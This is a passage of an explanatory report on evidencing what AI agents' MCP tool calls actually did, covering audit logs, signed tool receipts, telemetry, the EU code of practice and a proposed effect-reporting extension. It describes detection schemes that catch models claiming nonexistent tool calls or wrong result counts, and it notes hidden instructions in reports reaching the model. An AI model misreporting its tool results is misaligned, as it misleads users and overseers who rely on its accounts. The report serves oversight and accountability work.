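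### Logs nearer to the effect

The best evidence of a tool call's effect usually comes from the system where the effect occurred. The database's audit log could show 412 changed records, the mail system's log could list nine recipients, and the storage company's log could show the upload. Those systems write their own logs, so the server's author can't prevent an entry by omitting logging code from the server.

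These logs are less useful for finding causes, because their entries would name the IT department's account, not the manager or Claude. An investigator needs the server's log or a trace to connect the account's activity to a particular tool call. Some services also log changes but not reads unless an administrator turns on read logging, so their logs may not show a suspected disclosure.

| Record | Who controls it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
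| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server log | Server operator | The server received a call and ran the code that writes the entry | Effects the author didn't log |
| Gateway log | Whoever runs the gateway | A message passed through, with its contents if the gateway reads and saves them | What the server did next |
| Audit log of the service acted upon | The service's operator | An account changed, sent or stored something | Which person or model request led to it |
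| Operating system records | Whoever manages the machine | A process started, and which process started it | What happened on other machines |
| Trace | The operator of each program | Which records belong to the same job | Whether those records are true or complete |

AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* says that gateway logs miss all local stdio calls and can lose the identity of the person behind a call. AuthZed has a commercial interest in these criticisms because it sells access-control software as an alternative, but the first follows from how stdio works. The second depends on the deployment, since a gateway that reads access tokens may be able to identify the user.

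For local servers, the operating system can record some of what the protocol's messages leave out. Origin's research on monitoring AI agents compares an agent's own event with the Windows record of the same tool call. The Windows record includes the process IDs of the new process and its parent. If a Slack server on a laptop starts a second program, an operating system record like this can show it even when the server's log doesn't.

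### Signed receipts

Someone with enough access can edit any of these logs. A digital signature makes later edits detectable. The signer uses a private key to compute a short code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the record. If even one character of the record changes, the check fails.

The signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact record, but not that the record is true. If the archive server signed "Archived 412 records." after the database had rejected 12 of them, the signature would be valid even though the number was wrong. A similar error can happen without dishonesty. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for long-running agents, notes that a system may sign a receipt before its storage operation is abandoned, and therefore distinguishes several levels of evidence. So the value of a receipt depends on what the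 signer could observe.

#### Receipts from the host's side

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software around the model runs each tool and creates a receipt. The receipt holds the tool's name, digests of the input and output, and details such as the number of results. The software then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If the model writes that it found five emails but the receipt records three, the user sees a warning.

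Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The method caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. The tool outputs were simulated, so the test could measure only whether a model's answer matched the tool's output, not whether that output was true. In the archive example, the assistant repeated the server's sentence accurately, so there would have been no mismatch to catch.

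The scheme is also weaker as evidence for outsiders. It uses HMAC, which creates and checks each receipt's code with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Basu says that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula doesn't include the count, so an investigator would have to recount the results from the saved output.

#### Receipts from a proxy

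Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, moves the signing key into a separate program that sits between the client and a stdio server. This proxy signs a receipt for each call and sorts the outcomes into four kinds:

- The tool ran and reported success.
- The tool ran and reported an error.
- The server rejected the request before running the tool.
- The server crashed during the call.

Maxwell's proxy marks a crashed call as executed but unsuccessful, where a host might report only that the tool was unavailable.

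In tests, the software detected all 200 altered receipts and correctly classified 40 calls, including ten in which the server crashed. A second part of the system, which checks the model's prose against the receipts, was less reliable. In 60 live exchanges, it flagged 25 of the 26 false claims but also 13 of the 34 accurate replies. Users might start ignoring the warnings if so many are false.

Maxwell excludes servers that report success but falsely describe what they did. The record is also complete only if the model has no other way to act, such as a built-in command line.

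Some proxies sign records of permission decisions. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, defines a receipt showing that a policy allowed or refused a call. Such a receipt could prove that the IT department's rules permitted `archive_records`, but not what the tool then did. *CATP* (2026), which describes signed authorization receipts for local agents, concedes that these receipts can't independently prove that the host was honest or in what order it acted.

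#### Receipts from the service that did the work

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that agents, hosts and their proxies all sit on the side of the party under examination. His protocol, Sello, has the called service sign instead:

1. The agent calls the service with an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token and does the work.
3. It writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and digests of the input and output.
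4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it.
5. It publishes the receipt in a public log designed to make later changes detectable.
6. The owner finds the receipts by searching for a digest of the token.

A receipt from the storage company would be strong evidence of the 38 MB upload, because it wouldn't depend on the archive server. But the manager might never find it. The archive server would use its own token with the storage company, and Sello would file the storage company's receipt under that token. A search by the manager's token would return only the archive server's receipt. The IT department could find the storage company's receipt if it had set up the archive server's token for Sello.

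Figuera also acknowledges that services can collude with the agent's operator, that a log can withhold matching receipts, and that an action leaves no receipt if it doesn't involve a participating service. No services had adopted Sello when he wrote.

| Scheme | Signer | What the researcher timed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basu | Software around the model | Checking one response | Under 15 ms |
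| Maxwell | Proxy | Checking one reply, on saved and live examples | 17.9 ms and 9.2 ms (medians) |
| Figuera | Called service | Creating and verifying one receipt | 0.45 ms and 0.28 ms (medians) |

Figuera's receipts are 467 bytes each. He timed them on a laptop with a mock log inside the same program, so his times leave out network delays. The computation is evidently a small obstacle, much smaller than getting thousands of services to manage keys and publish receipts.

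Making receipts optional would make them easier to adopt but weaken the evidence. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested receipts in which a receiver states that it admitted a message. The checker rejected all 700 correctly signed receipts whose details didn't match. But in optional mode it accepted 100 test cases with a receipt missing, so a dishonest party would do better to leave out a receipt than to forge one.

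Model platforms can also sign their models' tool requests. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's API attaches a signature to Gemini 3's tool requests and rejects the next message if a required signature is missing. The signature helps the provider confirm that nobody altered its model's earlier output, but it can't show whether a tool ran.

### How a record could reach the model provider

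All these records stay with the people who keep them unless someone sends them on. The simplest way for the provider to get them is for the IT department to volunteer them. After an accident, it could send Anthropic its log, the time of the call and, if known, the identifier `toolu_01`. A host could also add an account of the call's effects to the conversation. The provider would then receive the account automatically, but so would the model, which might follow instructions hidden in it.

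A provider's terms could require customers to report accidents, but this duty would bind only the customer who agreed to it. In the archive example, that customer is the assistant's maker. The IT department has the evidence but may have no contract with Anthropic. An investigator should therefore check who agreed to the provider's terms as well as what they require.

#### Telemetry in the provider's own applications

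Telemetry is data that software sends out about its own operation. The OpenTelemetry events that Origin examined in Claude and in OpenAI's Codex go to a listener that the user sets up, on the same machine or elsewhere. An employer could use these events to monitor its staff's tool calls without Anthropic or OpenAI receiving a copy. Tool output comes through a separate tracing feature, which was still in beta.

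The application's maker may separately collect other data, such as the Claude Code transcripts that Anthropic can store for organisations. The configuration shows where the OpenTelemetry events go, but the application may also upload other data.

#### The EU code of practice

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for providers of the most capable models. The chapter covers how these providers track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. One method it gives is to make it easier for downstream companies (those that build on a provider's model), users and others to pass on relevant information, for example by telling them where to report.

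This leaves the effort to the provider. The code doesn't require the IT department to tell Anthropic anything, and it doesn't create a feed that reports the effects of tools. It also concerns serious incidents, such as deaths, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, and nine unexpected emails would fall far short of that.

### What a reporting extension would need

Developers could build an upstream report as an optional MCP extension, without changing the core protocol. *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) sets out the rules. An extension's name must start with a domain its author controls. The client and server each declare support for it, and software development kits must leave it off until a developer turns it on. If only one side supports the extension, that side must fall back to ordinary MCP behaviour or, if the extension is mandatory, reject the request.

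Under the July revision, a client could declare an invented extension in each tool call and attach a random reference:

```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
    "extensions": {"com.example/effect-reports": {}}},
  "com.example/effect-reports": {"callRef": "c7e1"}}
```

The server would return a report in the result's `_meta` field:

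```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/effect-reports": {
    "callRef": "c7e1",
    "complete": true,
    "effects": [
      {"action": "archived", "count": 412, "status": "done"},
      {"action": "emailed", "count": 9, "status": "queued"},
      {"action": "copied", "megabytes": 38, "status": "done"}]}}
```

The server should send the report to the client and let the host forward it to the provider, as with sampling. The provider would need to give the host an address for reports that is separate from the conversation, and MCP can't create one.

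**A link to the model's request.** The host would privately record that `c7e1` belongs to `toolu_01` and give the provider `toolu_01`. Sending `toolu_01` to the server as well would be simpler, but its format would reveal that the host reached the model through Anthropic's API. If the server asks for more input, the client makes a second tool call, so both calls must carry the same reference. A long job that becomes a task would also need to keep that reference.

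A description of effects could use a short list of standard actions, which would let a provider compare reports from many servers, although authors would also need a way to describe anything unusual. Each entry should distinguish finished work from work that the server has only requested. The `complete` field lets an author state that the list may have gaps, for example because a supplier did part of the job.

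Two parties have to consent. The server operator decides what leaves its systems, and the user or her employer decides what the host forwards. Asking the manager after every call would soon become tiresome, so most organisations would probably set a policy once, such as sending counts but no names. The nine account owners would have no say either way, which is a good reason to leave them out of the report.

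A failed report must never make a successful tool call look like an error, because the model might repeat the call and send nine people a second email. If no report arrives, the host should record the effects as unknown, since an empty list would wrongly suggest there were none. A server that fails partway could put its report in the error's `data` field. If the server crashes, the host could tell the provider only that a call went out and no report came back. A reporting extension should treat errors, empty results, retries and refusals as distinct events, as does the audit trail for agents described in *Actions with Receipts* (2026).

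Alexander advises clients and servers to treat data from any extension as untrusted, and that would include these reports.

#### Proposals in the MCP project

No accepted proposal provides for upstream reports. The Model Context Protocol index lists 46 accepted or final proposals, the newest from October 2026, and none has a title about reporting effects, issuing receipts or sending information to model providers. The index doesn't include open drafts, so a proposal could exist at an earlier stage.

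Several other efforts come near the subject:

- Proposal 2809, the companion to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), concerns which servers a host should admit.
- A draft on interceptors, which WorkOS describes, would give companies a standard place to add functions such as audit logging. The MCP project has set up a working group for it.
- Someone in the project's discussions suggested sending traces through MCP messages. The plan for one server listed on Glama calls the idea controversial and sends its traces straight to a collector instead.

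The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November 2026 doesn't include upstream reports among its five priority areas. It does include plans for ways for servers to tell clients that work has finished, which could carry a late report as far as the host. The maintainers also want to define which role an extension applies to. They list host, client, server and agent, but not model provider.

A proposal outside the priority areas waits longer for review and has to meet a higher standard. An extension also needs a working group, named maintainers and a working version in one of the official software development kits to become official. Developers can publish an unofficial extension without any of this, but its reports would reach a model provider only if that provider agreed to accept them.
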